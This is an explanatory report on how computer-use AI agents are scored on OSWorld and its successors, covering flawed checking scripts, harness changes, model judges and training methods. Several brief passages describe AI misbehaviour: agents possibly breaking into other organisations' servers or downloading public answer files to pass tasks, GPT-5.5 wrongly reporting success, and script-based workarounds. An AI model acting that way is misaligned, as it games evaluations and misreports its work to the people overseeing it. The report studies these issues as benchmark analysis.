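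Some evidence suggests that scripts accept bad work. The zoom task is one example, and *Veritas* (2026) found many more in other benchmarks by running deliberately flawed solutions through their official checks. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the checks for 27 of the 82 tasks examined accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the testers removed part of it. These figures count flawed tasks, not runs in which an agent benefited from a flaw, and neither benchmark shares OSWorld's scripts.

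An agent with internet access could also pass a task by downloading the finished file instead of making it, because OSWorld's reference files are public. Epoch AI knew of no such case, but *OSWorld-Pro* cites a 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents may break into other organisations' servers to get answer keys.

### Judging every step

Researchers at NVIDIA published *OSWorld-Pro* in September 2026 to evaluate how agents work as well as what they produce. It has 305 new tasks, which people divided into 2,814 subgoals with a model's help. In one task, the agent must prepare a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a presentation. The 13 subgoals include creating the spreadsheet, adding the chart and copying it to a slide. Later subgoals depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent cannot copy a chart it has not made.

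The judge is a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that receives every screenshot and action of a run in a single request, along with the agent's reasoning. It labels each step by which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. To test the judge, people with experience of such work labelled an existing set of runs in the same way, producing more than 67,000 labels in over 5,000 hours.

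In *OSWorld-Pro*, a task counts toward the main score only if the agent completes every subgoal that people considered feasible. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, which the abstract contrasts with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two scores may come from different models. The main text attributes the 83.4% to "the top Opus model", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the same OSWorld score for Opus 4.8. On the new tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 77.7%.

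The drop may be due to harder tasks as well as stricter judging. The new tasks involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some use unfamiliar versions of Linux, although agents are allowed 250 steps instead of 100. The drop was much larger for Minimax M3, an open model, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on the new tasks. Two agents eight points apart on OSWorld can therefore be much further apart on longer and less familiar work.

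The labels for each step help explain such differences. Minimax M3's clicks advanced a feasible subgoal 39.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. In one run that OSWorld would have recorded as an ordinary success, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but also spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

Scoring by subgoals can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, but Opus 4.8 finished more whole tasks (77.7% against 74.8%). With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, that works out to roughly 2.5 missed subgoals per failed task for Sol and 5.5 for Opus, so Sol's failed runs were probably closer to completion. The better choice depends on whether someone is available to finish a nearly complete job.

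### What the model judge gets wrong

As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal. Independent human reviewers agreed 95.6% of the time, so the model is nearly as reliable as a person on this question. It was much weaker at judging whether a subgoal was feasible (61.9 on an accuracy measure, against 91.6 for people) and whether a step made progress (74.7 against 94.1).

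Feasibility is harder to judge because a menu option may appear not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. The judge was too optimistic. At its highest reasoning effort, it marked feasibility as "no" in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. This weakness affects the figures on wasted steps and useful clicks most, and the main score less, because people decided which subgoals were feasible.

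However, a small error rate per subgoal matters when one missed subgoal fails the whole task. If errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only 57% of typical tasks, which have about nine subgoals each, and the human reviewers would do so in 66%. Real errors probably cluster in a few confusing runs, so the true figures should be higher, but many tasks will still contain at least one wrong judgement.

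The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, might also be biased towards itself. *OSWorld-Pro* cites Sol's ranking of itself below four Claude models as some evidence against this. The evidence is weak because Sol's true rank is unknown, and a biased judge could still rank itself fifth. Comparing Sol's scores with those of a judge from another company would be a better test, but only OpenAI's models could accept hundreds of screenshots in one request.

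### Same model, different harness

A score can also change while the tasks and the model stay the same. In May 2026, Anthropic published a document that revised Claude Opus 4.7's OSWorld-Verified score to 82.8%. The document does not give the earlier score, but LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists it as 78.0%. The 4.8-point difference equals about 17 of the 361 tasks.

Anthropic had made two changes to its harness. It fixed a bug that occurred when the model used batching with the zoom tool, which enlarges part of the screen. It also raised the model's output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. A model set to reason at length may reach the lower limit before issuing an action. The published results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

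Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% with the new harness. That is 5.4 points above its predecessor's old score but only 0.6 points above its predecessor's revised score, so most of the apparent gain came from the change in harness.

It also reversed a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose score of 78.7% is slightly above the old result for Opus 4.7 and about four points below the new one. Anthropic used the published score for GPT-5.5 and did not run the model in its own harness.

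Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting its models' performance, and argues that the new settings better reflect real use. This is reasonable, since a bug in a tool is not a weakness of the model. But a company has more reason to look for bugs that lower its own score than for bugs that raise it, and no reason to look for bugs that lower a competitor's score.

### Comparing two scores

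*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified for a computer-use agent based on Alibaba's Qwen models. This is 2.8 points, or about ten tasks, above Opus 4.8. Whether the gap means the Qwen agent is better depends on the conditions of both tests.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| Version | OSWorld-Verified, 361 tasks | OSWorld-Verified, 360 tasks |
| Step budget | 100 | 100 |
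| Tools | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard, zoom tool, batching | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard; no direct access to a terminal |
| Number of runs | Average of five | Apparently one |
| Who ran it | Anthropic | Qwen-CUA's developers |

A benchmark version needs a date as well as a name because its instructions have kept changing. Even the number of impossible tasks varies. *Qwen-CUA* counts nine among the 26 GIMP tasks, while the original benchmark had ten.

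The step budget is the same here, but changing it can more than double a score. In XLANG Lab's own tests, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take. Batching actions can also affect a score, because it lets an agent get more done in 100 steps.

Differences in tools can favour either agent. A zoom tool helps with small targets, and direct access to a terminal would help with the many tasks that a script can do. An agent without direct access can still run commands by opening a terminal window on the desktop and typing in it.

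The average of several runs is more reliable than a single run, and much more reliable than the best of several. The OSUniverse study reported the best run, which for OpenAI's agent was almost five points above its worst. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in the agent's behaviour, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With about 360 tasks and a score near 85%, that uncertainty is almost four points either way when predicting success on similar work. Two agents tested on the same tasks can be compared more precisely if the task-by-task results are available.

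Finally, a company that tests its own agent can tune the harness to it, and usually copies its competitors' scores from their reports, as *Qwen-CUA* does for most of the models it lists. A difference of two or three points is more convincing if one team ran both agents on the same version of the tasks with the same limits, and published the screenshots so that others can check the verdicts.

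## From 15% to above the human score: model generations on OSWorld, 2024–2026

In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks from screenshots. By August 2026, several models completed about 85%, and one system built around a model reached 90.2%.

The official results divide entries into three kinds. Xie and colleagues define a general model as one that can do other work besides operating computers, such as conversation or programming. A specialised model is trained only to operate computers. An agentic framework, such as Agent S2 or GTA1, combines one or more models in a fixed workflow.

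### Single models

The table covers general and specialised models working alone. The rows marked "official" come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Developers reported the other scores themselves, and Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists those from September 2025 onwards. A dash means Steel.dev lists no step budget.

| Date | Model | Score | Version | Step budget | Source of score |
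|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original | 15 | Anthropic |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | Original | 50 | Anthropic |
| Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent (Operator) | 38.1% | Original | 200 | OpenAI |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | Original | 100 | Anthropic |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Verified | – | Anthropic |
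| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | – | Anthropic |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | – | OpenAI |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Verified | 100 | Official |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | Verified | 100 | Official |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | 100 | Official |
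| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Verified | 100 | Official |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Verified | – | Alibaba |
| Sep 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | Verified | – | Xiaomi |

The early rows are hard to compare because the step budgets differ. Claude 3.7 appears to be ten points behind OpenAI's agent, which was allowed twice as many steps. In the official runs on OSWorld-Verified, where both had 100 steps, Claude 3.7 scored 35.6% and a later version of OpenAI's model scored 30.5%.

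The largest jump came in 2025, from 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 62.9% for its successor, Sonnet 4.5, in the official results with 100 steps. Each later generation added less, partly because fewer tasks remained unsolved. Sonnet 4.5 failed 38.6% of the tasks in Anthropic's own test, and nine months later Fable 5 failed 15%.

These scores depend on more than model size. Holo3, a specialised model from the French company H Company, has 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on 3 August, scored less than six points higher with 2.4 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many.

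Scores have levelled off since June 2026. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5, averaged 85.0% over five runs. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 85.4% under the same conditions. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks, so some of the remaining failures are weak evidence of the models' abilities.

Developers have begun to use a harder benchmark instead. Anthropic reported a score for Opus 5 in July 2026 on OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab had released in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score on it in September. Opus 5's official score on the older benchmark is 83.4%, the same as the score Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8. The drop from 83.4% to 75.7% in *OSWorld-Pro* may therefore involve only one model after all.

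### Systems built around models

Frameworks usually scored higher than the best single models, but they often contained the same models. All the systems below were allowed 100 steps except CoACT-1, which was allowed 150.

| Date | System | Models inside | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | CoACT-1 | Computer-Using Agent, o3 and o4-mini | 60.8% |
| Oct 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | GPT-5 | 69.9% |
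| Dec 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% |
| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Not named | 90.2% |

The Intelligence-Indeed Agent comes from a Hangzhou company that has built office automation software since 2018. It made one attempt per task and could run code directly, which helps on the many OSWorld tasks that a script can do. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, quotes the founder, Sun Linjun, who credits the harness rather than the underlying model for the result. He says the harness governs how the agent divides a task, chooses tools and recovers from errors.

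The article puts the agent 6.6 points ahead of the runner-up, a gap consistent with Pointer's score of 83.6%. Fable 5's official score of 86.0%, dated 1 August, reduces the lead to 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks. Sun also describes 90% as the point at which agents become dependable enough for industry. However, while the agent passed all 24 operating-system tasks and 24 of the 26 image-editing tasks, it scored 78.8% on the 93 tasks that span several applications. These tasks most resemble the order processing and production planning that Sun wants to automate.

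How much a framework adds is difficult to tell. Pointer's system scored 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.4 points above the model's own 72.1% in the official results. But Anthropic later fixed faults in its own harness and measured 78.5% for Sonnet 4.6 alone, so a better basic harness could account for about two thirds of that difference. With Opus 4.7, Pointer's system scored 83.6%, less than one point above the 82.8% that Anthropic measured for the model alone.

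### The first scores above 72.36%

The date when agents first outscored people on OSWorld depends on which results count. TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for its OSAgent in October 2025, after training it partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines, but that score does not appear in the official results. Agent S3 reached 72.6% in December, but only by making ten attempts at each task and choosing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first single model in Steel.dev's list to pass the human baseline, with 72.7% in February 2026.

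Opus 4.6 beat the human score by only 0.34 percentage points, or about one task out of 361, and Agent S3's lead was less than one task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was above the human score in Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, another collection of results, which lists it at 72.5%, but below it in the official run, at 72.1%.

GPT-5.4's 75.0% was not clearly above the human baseline, because the choice of tasks alone makes a score near 72% uncertain by more than four points either way. Holo3's 80.4% in April was the first official single-model score clearly above it. The baseline still comes from the tasks as they were before repair.

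Some models' scores in early 2026 may have been too low. Sonnet 4.6 matched the human baseline in March, but it later scored 78.5% in Anthropic's corrected harness, six points above that baseline.

### Finding the right place to click

Inaccurate clicks were the most common fault in 2024, so developers trained models on screenshots paired with the coordinates of click targets. In an early example, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count pixels.

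Official results from July 2025 suggest that grounding could matter a lot. With 100 steps, OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model without special training for screens, scored 23.0% alone. It scored 51.0% when it only planned the actions and Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding, supplied the positions. The gap was wider with 15 steps, where the pair scored 42.4% and o3 alone scored 9.1%. The prompts for the two agents also differed, so grounding may not explain the whole gap.

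Later general models learned to do this themselves. ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding alone, with 1,581 instructions for 23 professional applications. On average, the target covers less than 0.1% of the screen. OpenAI reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, both without tools for enlarging the image.

Newer models also receive sharper images. In its ScreenSpot-Pro tests, Anthropic limited images to 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. A standard OSWorld screen is 1,920 pixels wide, so it would need to shrink by at least 18% to fit the older limit but could keep its full width under the newer one.

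### Practice tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, requires many tasks whose results a program can check. Maths problems have known answers and programming exercises have tests, but a desktop task starts with only a computer and an instruction, so someone has to write the check. Writing each check for OSWorld took about two hours.

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, automated this work with three AI agents. The first proposes a task and writes its checking script. The second checks that the instruction is clear and the script's logic is sound. The third tries the task in a live desktop to see whether the goal is reachable and the script scores the result correctly. If the second or third agent finds a fault, the task can go back for another round. With more than 100 agents running in parallel, the system produced over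 24,000 checkable tasks.

Many of these tasks were useless for training because they were too easy or too hard. The learning method, GRPO, runs a task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four of eight attempts succeed, the successes score above average and the failures below, and the model learns from the difference. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing and the computing time is wasted.

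Lv and colleagues used two methods to keep tasks at a suitable level. When the model failed a task, the system located the first step that went wrong and split the task into smaller ones. When the model succeeded, the system joined related tasks into a longer one. During training, tasks that the model completed about half the time came up most often. If p is the recent success rate on a task, the task's weight in the draw is:

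weight = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task with a success rate of 50% has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at 25% or 75%, and to 0.28 at 10% or 90%. The weights did not apply to a fifth of each batch, so that the model also tried tasks that would otherwise rarely come up.

Training raised the OSWorld score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 41.8% to 68.7%. Kimi K2.5, which has about 100 times as many parameters, scored 63.3%. In one successful run of 47 steps, the trained model found a desktop theme on a website, downloaded and unpacked it, and applied it with typed commands.

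The experiment is good evidence that practice with automatic checks raises accuracy, since two other models also improved. But the practice tasks, like OSWorld's, ran on desktops whose software the task-writing agents had studied in advance. The gain could be smaller in programs the practice tasks did not cover.

### More steps, for models that could use them

A larger step budget also raised scores, but its effect depended on the model. The official results include four models with three budgets each:

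| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

All four models did better with 50 steps than with 15, but raising the limit to 100 helped only Sonnet 4.5. The small declines for the other three are probably chance, since most figures come from a single run. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an agent stuck in a loop after 50 steps will usually be stuck after 100, whereas one that notices its mistakes can use the extra steps to correct them.

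In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% with 15 steps in 2024, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with the same limit a year later. Repairs to the benchmark may have contributed to that 28-point gain. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 steps added another 20 points, bringing Sonnet 4.5 to 62.9%. More than half of the total rise therefore came without any extra steps.

### Ten attempts at the same task

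An agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try, and different models fail on different tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used this to raise the score of Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2, from 62.6% to 72.6%.

The first gains came from improving single attempts. Removing S2's separate layer for planning subgoals raised its score with GPT-5 from 48.8% to 57.9% and cut the average time per task from 2,367 to 1,133 seconds. Subgoals could become outdated, and newer models could keep track of a short plan without them. S3 can also pass work to a coding agent, for example to change many files at once, which raised the score to 62.6% and cut the average time to 891 seconds, or almost 15 minutes. Accuracy and speed improved together because the agent made fewer than half as many model calls.

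The next stage was to run S3 ten times on each task and select one result. Ten full recordings contain too many screenshots for a model to compare, so the system condenses each into a short account. For every step, a model compares the screen before and after the action and describes what changed. For a click, it also receives an enlarged image of where the agent clicked, which helps it catch cases in which the agent wrote that it had saved a file but missed the Save button. A judge model then reads all ten accounts, along with the first and last screenshots, and picks the best run.

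Making several attempts at each task and having a judge choose among them raised GPT-5's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Choosing among five attempts with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6%, narrowly above the human baseline. The choice of judge mattered as much as the number of attempts. GPT-5 Mini scored 49.8% with one attempt and 60.2% with ten, but only 50.4% when a different judge rated each of the ten separately.

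This method suits a benchmark better than a user's own computer. OSWorld can create ten identical virtual machines and discard nine, but a user who asks an agent to send an email or order groceries needs the task done only once. The method could work for jobs that produce a file, such as a spreadsheet, because the user can keep one version and delete the others.

### Ten points for 13 more minutes

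Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) argue in *Agent Alpha* that restarting a task from the beginning wastes effort. If an agent makes a mistake after nine correct steps, a new attempt has to redo all nine. Agent Alpha instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games, to return to an earlier point and try something else from there.

The search treats each state of the computer as a point on a branching path. In each round, Agent Alpha selects a promising point and tries up to five different actions from it. A model compares the resulting screens side by side and gives each a score between −1 and 1. The agent then updates the values of the earlier points on that path and starts the next round, up to a limit of 20. It chooses where to continue by the highest value of:

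best score found on this branch + c × √(visits to all branches / (visits to this branch + 1))

The first term favours branches that have led to good results, and the second favours those the agent has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance. Using the best score matters because one working route is enough. When Tang and colleagues used the average score instead, success fell from 64.27% to 45.42%. Scoring each action separately rather than side by side lowered success to 57.96%.

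Tang and colleagues compared Agent Alpha with Agent S3, which made three attempts of up to 30 steps each. Both used GPT-5-mini.

| | Agent S3 | Agent Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54.29% | 64.27% |
| Average steps | 8.88 | 7.98 |
| Average time | 313 seconds | 1,116 seconds |

Agent Alpha was ten points more accurate than S3 but took 3.6 times as long, so some of its accuracy came from the extra time. Its step count was lower, but that count covers only the route that succeeded, while the time includes the search for it. People needed a median of 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks, so S3 took about three times as long as a person and Agent Alpha about ten times as long.

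The averages cover only successful tasks and leave out the time for starting the computer. They cannot be compared with S3's 891 seconds in the earlier study, which used a different model and more steps. Agent Alpha's average may also be higher because it includes some harder tasks that S3 failed.

The extra search helped much more in some applications than in others. Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that S3 failed, including 11 of 12 in GIMP and all six in VS Code, but only 7 of the 58 that span several applications. Judging by the overall success rates, it also failed about 20 tasks that S3 completed. Long tasks remained difficult partly because the agent lost track of earlier information and could not always restore an earlier state exactly.

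With the stronger GPT-5.2 and adjusted settings, Agent Alpha scored 77.29%. GPT-5.4 soon scored 75.0% and Holo3 80.4% without a search, so users who waited for the next generation of models could get similar accuracy without repeated attempts.

### Forecasts and time horizons

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. They predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025. At the end of July, the best official result was 56.0%, for a framework based on o3, and the best single model scored 43.9%. Agent S3 passed 65% in October with ten attempts per task, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in November with one attempt.

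The prediction was therefore three to five months early, depending on whether frameworks count, a small error given that the leading model had scored 38.1% in January. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their scenario and concluded that measurable progress across all their predictions for 2025 had run at about two thirds of the expected pace.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, compared computer use with other skills in July 2025. It measured each skill by time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, which Ord calls a half-life. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software and reasoning tasks. Horizons for computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

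A horizon of a few minutes at most fits OSWorld's own figures. The best agents of July 2025 completed about half the tasks, and the median task took people under two minutes. The same method would be of little use for the models of 2026. Researchers need enough failed tasks to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, and Fable 5 completes about 85% of OSWorld.

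## OSWorld 2.0 (2026): tasks that take a person over an hour

By mid-2026, several models completed more than 80% of OSWorld's tasks, but few of those tasks resemble a whole piece of office work. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and most tasks use a single application. On 26 June 2026, XLANG Lab announced OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *OSWORLD 2.0* that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single actions, such as a click or a typed command) per task, compared with about 30 on OSWorld.

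### Long jobs on copies of real websites

A task qualified only if its difficulty came from steps that depend on one another, so repeating a short job 50 times would not count. About 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or online services. Others stay within one demanding program. In one, the agent must rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD.

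Around 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use at scale, and tasks proposed by a language model were often strings of unrelated operations. The benchmark therefore mostly reflects how well-informed outsiders understand professional work.

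The human times are also approximate. Two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. Their main results don't include a human success rate to compare with the 72.36% that people scored on OSWorld.

Website redesigns and CAPTCHAs had broken many of OSWorld's tasks. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by running its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service (MailHub), a bank (VaultBank) and a team chat (TeamChat). Most have invented names so that an agent does not open the real Gmail by mistake. Each release uses fixed versions of the tasks, websites and software, and any correction goes into a new, dated release. This is an improvement on OSWorld-Verified, whose instructions kept changing under the same name.

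### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and accommodation reimbursed. The agent must complete a claim in an expense system called ExpenseFlow. The information it needs is in six places:

| Source | What the agent needs from it |
|---|---|
| Reimbursement guideline | The account code for each type of expense, and the rules for attachments |
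| Email inbox | Receipts for the registration, the flights and two Airbnb stays |
| Bank account | The matching charges |
| An earlier expense claim | The user's employee number and cost centre |
| An email that arrives during the task | A change that affects the claim |
| The user | An answer about an inconsistency in the evidence |

The receipts are realistic enough to cause mistakes. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights for $1,846.00, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent has to enter the total, $2,353.99, and check that it matches the bank charge.

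In one run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and then opened the inbox. It examined the Airbnb receipts around step 100, found the employee number in the earlier claim at step 139 and checked the travel charges at step 249. At step 274 it wrote a short program to assemble three evidence documents. It filled in the form and submitted the claim at step 492.

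The new email tests whether the agent revisits its earlier decisions, since a claim that was correct at step 200 may be wrong by step 300. The question to the user tests whether the agent recognises that it needs information that isn't on the computer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from facts the task's author supplied.

An agent handled this well in another task, a student visa application. It had completed nine questionnaires when it noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. It stopped and asked for a new certificate. When the user supplied one, the agent questioned that too, because its account number and deposit date matched the original's.

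The agent submitted an expense claim with errors in the location for the daily allowance and without some of the required images. It should have compared every field and attachment with the evidence before submitting. The run earned 76% of the available marks. An employer would probably have returned the claim, leaving the user to find the errors in a form that took the agent almost 500 steps to complete.

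### Partial score and binary completion

A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, each worth a share of the task's marks. As on OSWorld, the scripts inspect only the final state of the computer, so an agent can meet the checkpoints in any order. The partial score is the average share of marks earned per task. Binary completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent meets every checkpoint. The expense claim therefore counts as 76% in the partial score and as zero in binary completion.

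The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents attempt five tasks, each with 25 equally weighted checkpoints:

| | Checkpoints met | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 24 on every task | 96% | 0% |
| Agent B | 25 on two tasks, 5 on the other three | 52% | 40% |

Agent A nearly finishes every task, but its user has to find and correct one mistake in each. Agent B finishes two tasks and leaves three that need redoing.

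The best agent in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks count as 100%, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest.

Most checkpoints are scripted tests of files and application data. Model judges determine 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score on any task. They answer yes-or-no questions about results that a script can't easily assess, such as an edited image or the wording of an email. In a test on 20 tasks, the benchmark's judge agreed with people on 98.5% of the model-judged checkpoints.

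The developers also looked for ways to score points without completing the task. For example, if a user wants the shortest walking route, a grading script that checks only the stops would accept a driving route. Two people and several agents tried each task before release.

Some scoring faults remain. Claude Opus 4.7 handled the visa application correctly but lost marks because of how the script compared the answers. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the runs and then verified its labels. They found a plausible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded state in about 40% of runs by each of three leading models. These mismatches include expired sessions and accidental resets, and many of the runs also contained real errors. Such faults affect binary completion more than the partial score because, as in *OSWorld-Pro*, one wrong verdict can fail a whole task.

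### When the facts change and when the picture changes

OSWorld 2.0 distinguishes two kinds of change during a run. Ten tasks involve a dynamic environment, where the facts of the task change while the agent works, usually through a new email or chat message. Six involve streaming interaction, where the screen changes after the agent observes it but before its action takes effect.

In one task with a dynamic environment, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form according to a manager's rules in TeamChat. As the agent reads the requests, the manager allows an exception for a camera. Later messages raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only once, at the start, would fill in the form using outdated rules.

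In a hotel-booking task that involves streaming interaction, a promotional pop-up drifts around the screen and blocks the page. The agent has correctly understood the user's request, which hasn't changed. But when it clicks where its screenshot showed the Close button, the pop-up has already moved.

The two problems need different remedies. Whether it is fast or slow, an agent can cope with new facts only if it rereads the messages before finishing. More careful reading doesn't help with the moving pop-up, because longer reasoning gives the pop-up more time to move.

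Yuan and colleagues consider some streaming tasks structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, but GPT-5.5 completed three of the six and Opus 4.7 two. GPT-5.5 succeeded at Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script into the page to read the pixels and press the keys. Such workarounds are little evidence of an agent's ability to react in time. Another benchmark, ChronotopeGym, tests that ability directly.

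### Results in June 2026

The first results came from seven models with a limit of 500 steps. Most used their highest reasoning setting, and some could batch their actions.

| Model | Batching | Binary completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 18.5% | 49.3% | 259,500 | $76.10 |
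| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 13.9% | 49.1% | 150,500 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 8.3% | 41.5% | 185,900 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | No | 4.6% | 22.3% | 70,800 | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | No | 4.6% | 22.1% | 63,000 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | No | 2.8% | 21.5% | 28,900 | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of the 108 tasks. With so few tasks, a rate near 20% is uncertain by almost eight percentage points either way. The gain from batching, for instance, was about two tasks for Opus 4.8.

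GPT-5.5 generated about a sixth as many tokens as Opus 4.8 and came within about five points of its partial score, but it completed fewer tasks. Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives roughly $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7 with batching, so GPT-5.5 was not the cheapest of the three despite its token savings.

Extra steps helped some models much more than others. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists scores for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps on its results page, *OSWorld 2.0*. Opus 4.7 without batching completed 4.6% of the tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at each limit. It rarely used the extra steps, because it usually stopped by itself. In the labelled runs, GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one of 108 cases, but stopped too early or wrongly reported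 success in 90.

### Short tasks were hard too

Yuan and colleagues analyzed four models' results by task length and found that every model's completion rate fell to zero on the longest tasks. The analysis did not include Opus 4.8.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
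| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row contains only 17 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 17 about 42% of the time, so the results suggest a very low success rate but don't show that agents cannot do these tasks.

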